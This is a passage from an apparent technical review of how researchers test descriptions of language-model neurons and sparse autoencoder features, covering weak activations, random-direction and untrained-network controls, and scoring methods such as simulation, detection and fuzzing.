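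Applying the percentages to language models calls for care. The measure adds up absolute changes, so many small helpful and harmful effects that would partly cancel out can still produce a large total. Neurons in an image network are also usually much less sparse than SAE features. If a neuron is somewhat active on nearly every image, setting it to zero is an unusual change even for an image that has little to do with its main concept.

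### Goodfire's work on neurons

In autumn 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found much stronger support for the importance of high activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They kept only the most active neurons in the chosen experts, 320 out of 4,096 per layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

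They also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Those ranges contain about 6% of a neuron's activations, far more than the top 20 excerpts cover.

Their descriptions of neurons also work best in this part of the range. A judge model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had predicted from the description. In the high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. These are good results for strong activations, but they don't show whether the same descriptions fit moderate ones.

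For the ablation, Tigges and colleagues ranked neurons against each other at each token, whereas Oikarinen and Weng ranked images for a single neuron. Suppose neuron A's maximum activation is 2 and neuron B's is 20. On a token where A is at its maximum and B is at a quarter of its maximum, their activations are 2 and 5. If only one can be kept, the method keeps B's moderate activation and removes A's strongest. The small rise in loss therefore shows that the model can do without most of its smaller activations at each token, but it does not directly show that each neuron's lower range is unimportant.

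The share of neurons a model can do without also varies a lot. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. Because larger models have many more neurons, the number needed per token still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

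The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's own model counts only neurons in the experts that the router chooses. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. That is still a small minority, so the basic finding holds, but 7.8% is unusually favourable.

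Expert neurons may also look selective partly because the router limits which tokens they receive. A neuron that receives only tokens about cooking will have top excerpts about cooking whatever it does. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

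The cutoff for weak activations also affects how many meanings a neuron seems to have. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. When he considers only strong activations in small samples he examined more closely, he estimates that around 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

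These estimates are far from the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues reported for neurons in 2023. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. The 2023 study used a much smaller model, so both results can be right. But Cammarata also counts small related offshoots as part of one job, and he says the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. A stricter reader could get a lower number from the same neurons.

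Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's modes by its role in the network, and they include random directions as a baseline. The baseline matters because a small number of modes would be weak evidence that neurons are special if random directions had equally few.

None of this transfers directly to SAE features. A neuron in these models is almost never exactly zero, so most of its weak activations are small values of the kind where an SAE feature would be zero. The finding that rounding weak activations to zero barely hurts the reconstruction is more relevant to SAE features. But it doesn't show how much moderate activations matter, and in the invented example more than a third of the on-topic firings were moderate.

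A feature's activation is a poor guide to its importance relative to other features on the same text. For one prompt in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. When the researchers ranked features by attribution, an estimate that also accounts for how the output responds to each feature, eight of the top ten were in that group.

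### Why weak firings look different

The simplest explanation is that a feature activates more strongly when there is more evidence for its concept. The DNA feature sometimes doesn't activate on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. "CAT" might be part of a DNA sequence or just a word, and a hundred more letters make it clear which. On this view, a weak activation is like a low-probability forecast and should often be wrong. Adding text that makes the concept clearer should then raise the activation.

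Weak activations could also come from related concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* that fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He thinks neurons start by detecting one thing and come to detect related things during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, the top excerpts show only the central part of a wider meaning, and the description should be broader or list the related concepts separately.

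Weak activations may instead be noise caused by interference between features. Suppose the directions of two features have an inner product of 0.2. When one feature has a strength of 10, it adds 2 to the other's match, even if the text is unrelated to the other's concept. An SAE can remove such noise with a negative bias. A bias of −3 would keep the second feature inactive in this case, but it would also lower every genuine activation by 3 and eliminate the weakest ones.

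The SAE may also have learned a slightly wrong direction, a possibility Bricken and colleagues mention for their own features. Suppose the learned direction is 10 degrees away from the best direction for the concept. A text with the concept at strength 10 gives a match of 10 × cos 10°, or about 9.8, so the top excerpts still look right. But a text without the concept can give a match of up to 10 × sin 10°, about 1.7, if it has strength 10 along the direction towards which the learned one is tilted. An error like this is very hard to notice in the strongest activations but can account for most of the weakest ones.

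Interference and a misaligned direction can produce identical dashboards. Interference occurs in the model itself, so it may also affect later layers, whereas a misaligned direction is a fault of the SAE that better training could correct. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and used an SAE to find a similar Arabic feature in it. Its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's, but those between 0 and 1 were more specific to Arabic script. So a feature can detect Arabic script without the original's weak firings on other text. Both the transformer and the SAE were different, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

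Finally, a description may fail on weaker excerpts because the description itself is slightly wrong. If a feature responds to famous structures and the bridge activates it most, "Golden Gate Bridge" will fit the top excerpts but not the weaker ones. A reader can test this by writing a broader description from the weak excerpts and checking whether it also fits the strong ones.

Checking which other features are active during the weak firings can help explain them. If the same unrelated feature is strongly active in most of them, the likely cause is interference or a misaligned direction. If the other features vary but the texts are recognisably connected to the description, the firings probably come from related concepts or weak evidence. This check takes little extra work with an SAE, which computes all its features' activations at once.

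## Comparisons with other corpora, random directions and untrained networks

A description can fit a feature's excerpts at every level of activation and still reflect the corpus more than the model. To check for this, researchers repeat the procedure with a different corpus, a random direction instead of the feature, or an untrained network. If the excerpts look just as coherent after the change, their coherence is weak evidence that the feature has a meaningful role in the model.

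### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues made the first two of these changes with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

| Corpus | Text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | a random subset of the English edition | 203,736 |
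| Toronto BookCorpus | online novels | 198,085 |

BERT puts a special marker in front of each input, and the vector at that marker often serves as a summary of the sentence. The researchers took this vector from the final layer, which gave them 768 numbers per sentence. They called each position in the vector a neuron. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences by its value and read the top ten from each corpus separately.

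On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton. On QNLI, they start with a date and report an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium in June 2006. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only the Quora list would have labelled the neuron "questions about song meanings" and had no reason to doubt that label.

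### The blind comparison

To find out how common this was, the researchers collected three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, and ten random sentences. Two of the researchers judged whether each set had a pattern. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could concern form as well as topic, so "very long sentences" counted.

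| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Chance | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.1 |

The last column covers only sets with a pattern, which had to fit at least three sentences.

A pattern was almost six times as likely in a neuron's top sentences as in random ones, so ranking by activation brings similar sentences together. But a pattern was no more likely in a neuron's top sentences than in those for a random direction. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a coherent list about which of the two it came from. The samples were small, so the true rates for neurons and random directions could still differ by about 20 percentage points either way.

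Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. This average probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons. The 25 sets split into 5, 8, 6 and 6 across the corpora, so each set seems to cover one neuron in one corpus, with some neurons appearing in more than one set.

The corpus also affected how often the annotators found any pattern. Both found one for all ten random directions on the Quora questions, but for only two of six on the novels.

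Szegedy and colleagues had found the same thing in image networks. Their captions show how flexible such judgments can be, because a description that includes "or" can fit almost any list. For example, they describe one random direction, whose top images are nearly all handwritten fives, as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

### Why random directions give coherent lists

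Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. The neuron's top sentences in each corpus are the ones whose vectors lie farthest in the neuron's direction, and these sentences differ when the corpora occupy separate regions.

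This explains why the pattern changes between corpora. The second cause, that sentences close together in the space tend to be alike, explains why there is a pattern at all. The sentences farthest along a direction are often close to each other, so they share a topic or a form even if the direction doesn't represent anything.

To test this, the researchers compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close they were to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. They measured the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical. The overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a statistically significant difference. They concluded that the patterns come mainly from similarity between neighbours, but with overlaps this small it's hard to say how much that similarity explains.

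Unusual sentences also appear in many neurons' lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions farthest from the others fill 48% of all top-ten places. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1%, or even 10%, of questions.

The third cause is the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so annotators may have imagined some of the patterns.

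### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The study distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

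A list of top sentences can look the same in all three cases, so the researchers looked for real directions using the whole activation range. They divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. They did this for all 768 neurons and for the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus.

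Within single corpora, the researchers found steady trends for 23–30% of the neuron–token pairs. Chance alone would give 1.7%, because only two of the 120 possible orders of five groups rise or fall steadily. The difference is strong evidence for directions that hold at least within one corpus. Only about 1.6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four corpora, but if the corpora were independent, chance would produce this in about one in 100 million pairs.

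So BERT does seem to have some global directions. The most consistent trends are for common tokens such as "can", "is", "was" and "she". A reader of ten questions about songs would hardly notice a slight excess of "is", so neuron 221 could have a global meaning that none of its three lists shows.

### What carries over to sparse features

The BERT result doesn't transfer directly to the features that researchers study now. The study uses "neuron" to mean an entry of the layer's output rather than a neuron inside an MLP. There is little reason to think these axes are special, so we should expect random directions to do about as well. The comparison might come out differently for MLP neurons, and in the image network that Bau and colleagues studied, a random rotation did remove most of the units that matched a concept.

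The vectors also summarise whole sentences, and the lists highlight no tokens, so the annotators could look for a pattern in any property of a sentence. With token activations, a pattern must also fit the marked tokens, which should rule out many accidental patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest repeating the study with token vectors and earlier layers. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs there as well.

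Sparsity should also help, though only partly. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every corpus yields a full list, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most text, so its list may be short or empty in a corpus without its concept. But the Hebrew feature from the previous section also fires weakly on other scripts. In a corpus without Hebrew, its top excerpts might be in Greek or Korean, and the obvious description of the feature would be wrong.

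Comparing the feature's peak activation on each corpus is a simple safeguard. If the feature reaches 9 on one corpus and only 2 on another, the top examples from the second corpus activate it only weakly, however coherent they look.

It is better to keep a separate list of top examples for each corpus than to merge the corpora. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora in the BERT study, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would come entirely from one corpus and the reader would not see the pattern from the other. Keeping the corpora separate also matters when researchers test descriptions, because scores depend on the corpus.

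### A random direction is not a meaningless one

Activations along a random direction in a trained network still depend on whatever structure the network has learned, so the BERT study does not show that neurons are meaningless.

Suppose a 768-dimensional space contains 10,000 learned features with directions scattered at random. A random direction would typically have an inner product of about 0.04 with any one of them, but about 0.14 with the closest. When that closest feature is very active, it raises the activation along the random direction more than most others can. Texts that strongly activate the feature may then make up many of the top examples, although the random direction is a poor detector of the feature's concept and responds slightly to thousands of other things.

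So top excerpts for a random direction can reflect something the network represents, but the comparison undermines the inference from "these excerpts have something in common" to "this feature is a unit the model uses". To test whether the network's learning matters at all, researchers need to compare it with an untrained network.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found areas in its brain that appeared to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

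The paper gives an example with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's internal values correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple classifier trained on them beat chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the first result. Effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network are harder to deal with, and the natural remedy is to run the same analysis on a random network and compare the results.

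In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. The shuffling preserved the overall distribution of the weights but destroyed their arrangement.

Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

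By contrast, the median automated score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. For these scores, Claude wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict the feature's activations on other excerpts. The difference was due to single-token features, defined as those whose strongest token was the same in all 20 excerpts from their top band. These features were more common in the shuffled model, where they also fired more consistently on one token, often even in their weakest band. A description such as "fires on 'span'" is easy to write and to predict from. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled model scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

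The trained model scored higher on two other measures. It did better on the human rating partly because that rating gives points for sensible promoted tokens. The other measure used only promoted tokens. Claude received a feature's description and 100 tokens, half drawn from those the feature promotes most and half random, and judged which ones could plausibly come next. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's features, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5 (chance) for the shuffled model's features.

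If a feature that fires on Arabic text also promotes Arabic tokens, that match is better evidence about the model than any list of excerpts. An SAE is trained only on activations, without information about what later weights do with them, so it can't have produced the match by copying patterns in the text.

### Random networks with high scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the test to deeper models. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

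- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace all the weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding

In the control, the same word gets a different vector every time it appears, so there should be nothing for a description to capture.

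Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly sampled features from each SAE, then used each description to tell correctly marked excerpts from incorrectly marked ones. The score was the probability of ranking a random correct excerpt above a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random models did worse relative to the trained ones at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the two models the researchers checked.

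A likely explanation is that a random network still gives each token a recognisable vector. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE may be able to find the same sparse features in the output. In experiments with toy data, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

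Examples from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B are consistent with this. One feature in layer 20 has "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" in its top excerpts. Llama described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, although a reader would notice "Stark" first. In the untrained model, a feature in layer 12 fires on "trainers", whether the word means people who train others or shoes.

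The trained model also had features with no clear pattern. One in layer 12 fires on parts of a programming sentence, an unreadable symbol and a file path, and its description is a long list of punctuation and grammatical elements. A few examples from each model wouldn't be enough to tell the models apart.

To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the activation in the top excerpts that falls on token t, the entropy is

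H = −Σ p_t log p_t

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way.

The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't evidence that a feature is meaningful. But in Pythia-6.9B, only the trained version had features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning features that fire on many different tokens but have descriptions that still predict when they fire.

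### Reconciling the results

Heap and colleagues write that the 2023 scores distinguished effectively between random and trained one-layer models. This is true of the human ratings and the promoted tokens, but the shuffled model had the higher median on the automated activation scores. The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to. In both, automated scores did not clearly favour the trained model, because random models have many single-token features that are easy to describe. Both studies found the difference between trained and random models among features that respond to more than one token.

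An invented example shows how an average can hide this:

| | Single-token features | Their score | Other features | Their score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 70% | 0.90 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Trained model | 30% | 0.90 | 70% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The averages are almost equal, although most of the trained model's features have no counterpart in the random model. Reporting single-token features separately would make the difference obvious.

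A test that requires several related tokens should also better separate trained models from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE, and repeated the search on randomly initialised copies. None of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75 in the random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in the random copy of Mistral 7B. A search without target concepts found one candidate among 200 in the random Mistral model and none in the other two random models. That candidate grouped tokens with no obvious connection, such as "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo".

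### SAEs with random parts

Random networks test whether the model's training matters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the SAE's own training matters. They kept the trained language model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- **Frozen decoder**: the directions that the SAE adds up to rebuild the activations are random and stay fixed.
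- **Soft-frozen decoder**: these directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder**: the directions that determine when each feature fires are random and stay fixed. The SAE can learn only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual measures detect meaningful features, the fully trained SAE should score well above the baselines. To test interpretability, the paper had GPT-4o mini describe 200 features per SAE from up to 15 top-activating excerpts each. The model then used each description to distinguish 50 excerpts that activated the feature from 50 random excerpts that did not. The main reported accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

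They used three other measures as well. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing tests how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the results for one SAE type in layer 12:

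| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across the two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The researchers ran the interpretability test only once per SAE, so we don't know how much those scores vary between runs.

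The probing result is still a useful warning. The test picks whichever of the SAE's 73,728 features best separates the two classes. With so many features, some will correlate with sentiment by chance, just as some spots in the dead salmon's brain appeared active in the fMRI scan.

### Which part of the SAE is random

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for top-activating excerpts, because the decoder has no influence on when a feature fires. If the decoder is frozen instead, the encoder can still learn to fire on, say, expressions of kindness. The excerpts would then be coherent because of what the SAE had learned, even though the feature's output direction was random.

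With a frozen encoder, the excerpts do come from random directions, as in the BERT study. The results were much worse, with about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. That is still more than one would want from random directions, but the scores were far below the trained SAE's average of 0.90.

This seems to conflict with the BERT study, where random directions did as well as neurons, but the tests differ. Annotators in the BERT study only had to find something that the top ten sentences shared, while GPT-4o mini's descriptions also had to predict activations of varying strength. A random direction can easily pass the first test and fail the second, since its top excerpts may share a topic that has little to do with its weaker activations.

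The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn about 37 degrees from its starting point. If a useful direction is perpendicular to that starting point, the decoder direction can turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder is extremely unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 could be very useful. The good editing score doesn't depend entirely on the loose limit, though. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, while explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

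*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds two qualifications. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the editing scores for trained and restricted SAEs were all close to 0.5, so only layer 12 provides much evidence on that measure. The review also describes a test by Makelov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen decoders were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling the circuit a model uses to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people.

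Evidence also suggests that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text, so these percentages don't apply directly to language models.

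### What each control rules out

Each comparison removes a different explanation for a coherent list, and only if the real feature does clearly better:

| Comparison | What a clear difference rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random excerpts | Any ten texts from this corpus would share the pattern | Any direction would give a pattern |
| A second corpus | The pattern is peculiar to the first corpus | Both corpora have the same bias |
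| Random directions in the same network | Every direction gives equally good excerpts | The feature mixes several concepts |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | Random detectors with learned thresholds do as well | The decoder directions are wrong |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | Learned detectors with random output directions do as well | The SAE has missed most of the model's features |
| SAE on a shuffled or untrained network | The text and the architecture are enough to produce the result | The model makes no use of the feature |

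A failed comparison is harder to interpret. If a random network also has a feature for "Stark", the description is correct for both networks' features, since both respond to the word. But finding such a feature is then no evidence that the trained model has learned anything about the word.

The easiest checks are comparisons with a second corpus and a handful of random directions, since neither requires new training. Comparison with an untrained network requires training a new SAE, so it is better suited to judging a whole method than a single feature. None of these comparisons shows that the model uses a feature, because a trained network may contain information that its later layers don't use.

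## Testing a description on held-out and random excerpts

A description of a feature is a prediction about when the feature will fire, and researchers can only test it on text that the explainer hasn't seen. Even when good controls show that the feature's top excerpts have more in common than chance would produce, the description of what they share may be wrong.

### Keeping the test text separate

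A description that listed only cancelled flights, trains, ferries and coaches would fit the earlier excerpts, but it would fail on a new excerpt about a cancelled tram.

Held-out excerpts should also come from different documents than those used to write the description. Otherwise, a long news story about a strike could supply one excerpt for writing the description and another for testing it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate sets of Wikipedia articles for writing and testing, with about 500,000 tokens in each.

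Methods that generate several descriptions and keep the best one, like that of Choi and colleagues, need a third set of excerpts to test the winner. Suppose a researcher compares 20 candidate descriptions on 50 excerpts, and each candidate is correct on about 70% of excerpts in general. Their scores will typically vary by six or seven percentage points by chance. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will score about 82% on those 50 excerpts but about 70% on 50 new ones.

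### What each kind of excerpt tests

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer might describe it too broadly, as the word "stop", or too narrowly, as "stop" after "don't". The table compares the two descriptions on four invented excerpts, assuming that the feature fires more weakly after "won't".

| Kind of excerpt | Text | Feature | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" |
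|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, strong | please don't stop now | fires | right | right |
| Held-out, weaker | the rain won't stop | fires | right | wrong |
| Random | the museum opens at ten | silent | right | right |
| Hard negative | she waited at the bus stop | silent | wrong | right |

Both descriptions score perfectly on strong and random excerpts. It takes the weaker excerpt to reveal that one is too narrow, and the hard negative to reveal that the other is too broad. Many published scores still come from strong and random excerpts alone, which catch descriptions that are completely wrong or so vague that they fit most text.

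Some researchers measure the feature and others measure the description, so the same number can have two names. A feature's sensitivity is its description's precision, and the feature's specificity is the description's recall. In the table, "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision.

### Simulation

The oldest of the automated tests is simulation, which OpenAI's researchers introduced in 2023 together with their GPT-4 descriptions. A model reads the description and a new excerpt and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. If s_t is the predicted activation at token t, a_t is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, the score is the correlation

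r = Σ (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √( Σ (s_t − s̄)² · Σ (a_t − ā)² )

In the earlier example, "Add two cups of flour", the activations are 0, 3, 10, 4 and 6. Given the description "units of measurement", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.81. Given "measured ingredients", it might predict 0, 5, 10, 5 and 10, for a correlation of 0.92. Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, so the simulator only needs to get the relative sizes right.

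The score depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator reads. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, from a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. These were higher than the random-only scores but still low for most neurons, averaging 0.147 in layer 10. Across all of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

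Top-and-random scores can also be too high. Suppose a feature's activations are 10, 6, 10 and 6 on the four tokens of a strong excerpt and zero on the four tokens of a random one. A simulator that predicts 8 for every token in the strong excerpt and 0 for every token in the random one gets a correlation of 0.94. Its predictions separate the two excerpts but don't show which tokens in the strong one activate the feature more. Computing a separate correlation within the strong excerpts would reveal this.

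The random half of the mixture is also too small to catch descriptions that are slightly too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five strong excerpts and five random ones. If a fraction p of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that the test includes at least one is

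1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in 1,000, that is 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description can get a perfect score even though half of what it describes doesn't activate the neuron.

OpenAI's researchers had a stricter test as well, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It puts the simulated activations into the model in place of the real ones and measures how much the model's predictions change:

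ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average change in the predicted next-token probabilities when the simulated activations replace the real ones. D(average) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them at every token. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average activation scores 0. The researchers mostly used correlation instead because this test takes a lot of computation and they found correlation a reasonable substitute.

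### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are silent on nearly all text, so predicting whether one fires is most of the work. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads the description and five unmarked excerpts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) writes the score out. For an excerpt c, let y(c) be 1 if the feature's activation is above zero at any token, and 0 otherwise. If ŷ(c) is the scorer's answer and C is the set of test excerpts, then

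detection score = (1/|C|) Σ 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)]

Each term in the sum is 1 when the scorer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the score is the share of correct answers.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with marked tokens and decides whether the marks are right. The formula is the same, except that y(c) is 1 if the feature fires on every marked token. For its first version in 2024, EleutherAI took seven activating excerpts from each decile of the activation range. It marked five correctly, and in the other two it marked random tokens on which the feature did not fire. The scorer's answers on the correctly marked excerpts mostly matched its detection answers, but it was very bad at noticing wrong marks. It helps to look at results for the two kinds of excerpt separately, since a scorer that approves nearly everything would get about 71% on this mixture.

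Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests that need less computation. Embedding scoring turns the description and the excerpts into vectors and checks whether activating excerpts lie closer to the description. Surprisal scoring checks whether the description makes activating excerpts easier for a language model to predict. To compare all five tests with human judgment, they had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 excerpts.

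| Test | The scorer's task | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | judge whether the marks are right | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | predict every token's activation | 0.60 | $3,600–18,700 |
| Detection | judge whether the feature fires | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | predict the text | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | compare vectors | 0.32 | about $50 |

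The costs are for 100 excerpts per feature. Those for the first three tests are based on Llama 70B as the scorer, at the prices of the time. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings at a fraction of the cost of simulation, so there is little reason to use simulation for large numbers of SAE features. The human ratings somewhat favour fuzzing, though, because the top rating was for descriptions that explained the activation of the tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests.

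Detection and fuzzing scores are most informative when they disagree. One feature of Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the scorer could match the marked "is" to the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, because many sentences contain a linking verb and the description didn't specify which ones activate the feature. Another feature fires on parts of web addresses. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which parts of an address were active.

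In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions of more than 500 features, each on 100 activating excerpts (ten from every decile) and 100 non-activating ones. The median score was about 0.75 on both tests, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned to the wrong features and about 0.55 for descriptions of features from an untrained SAE. So the descriptions are informative, but a scorer using a typical one is still wrong about one time in four.

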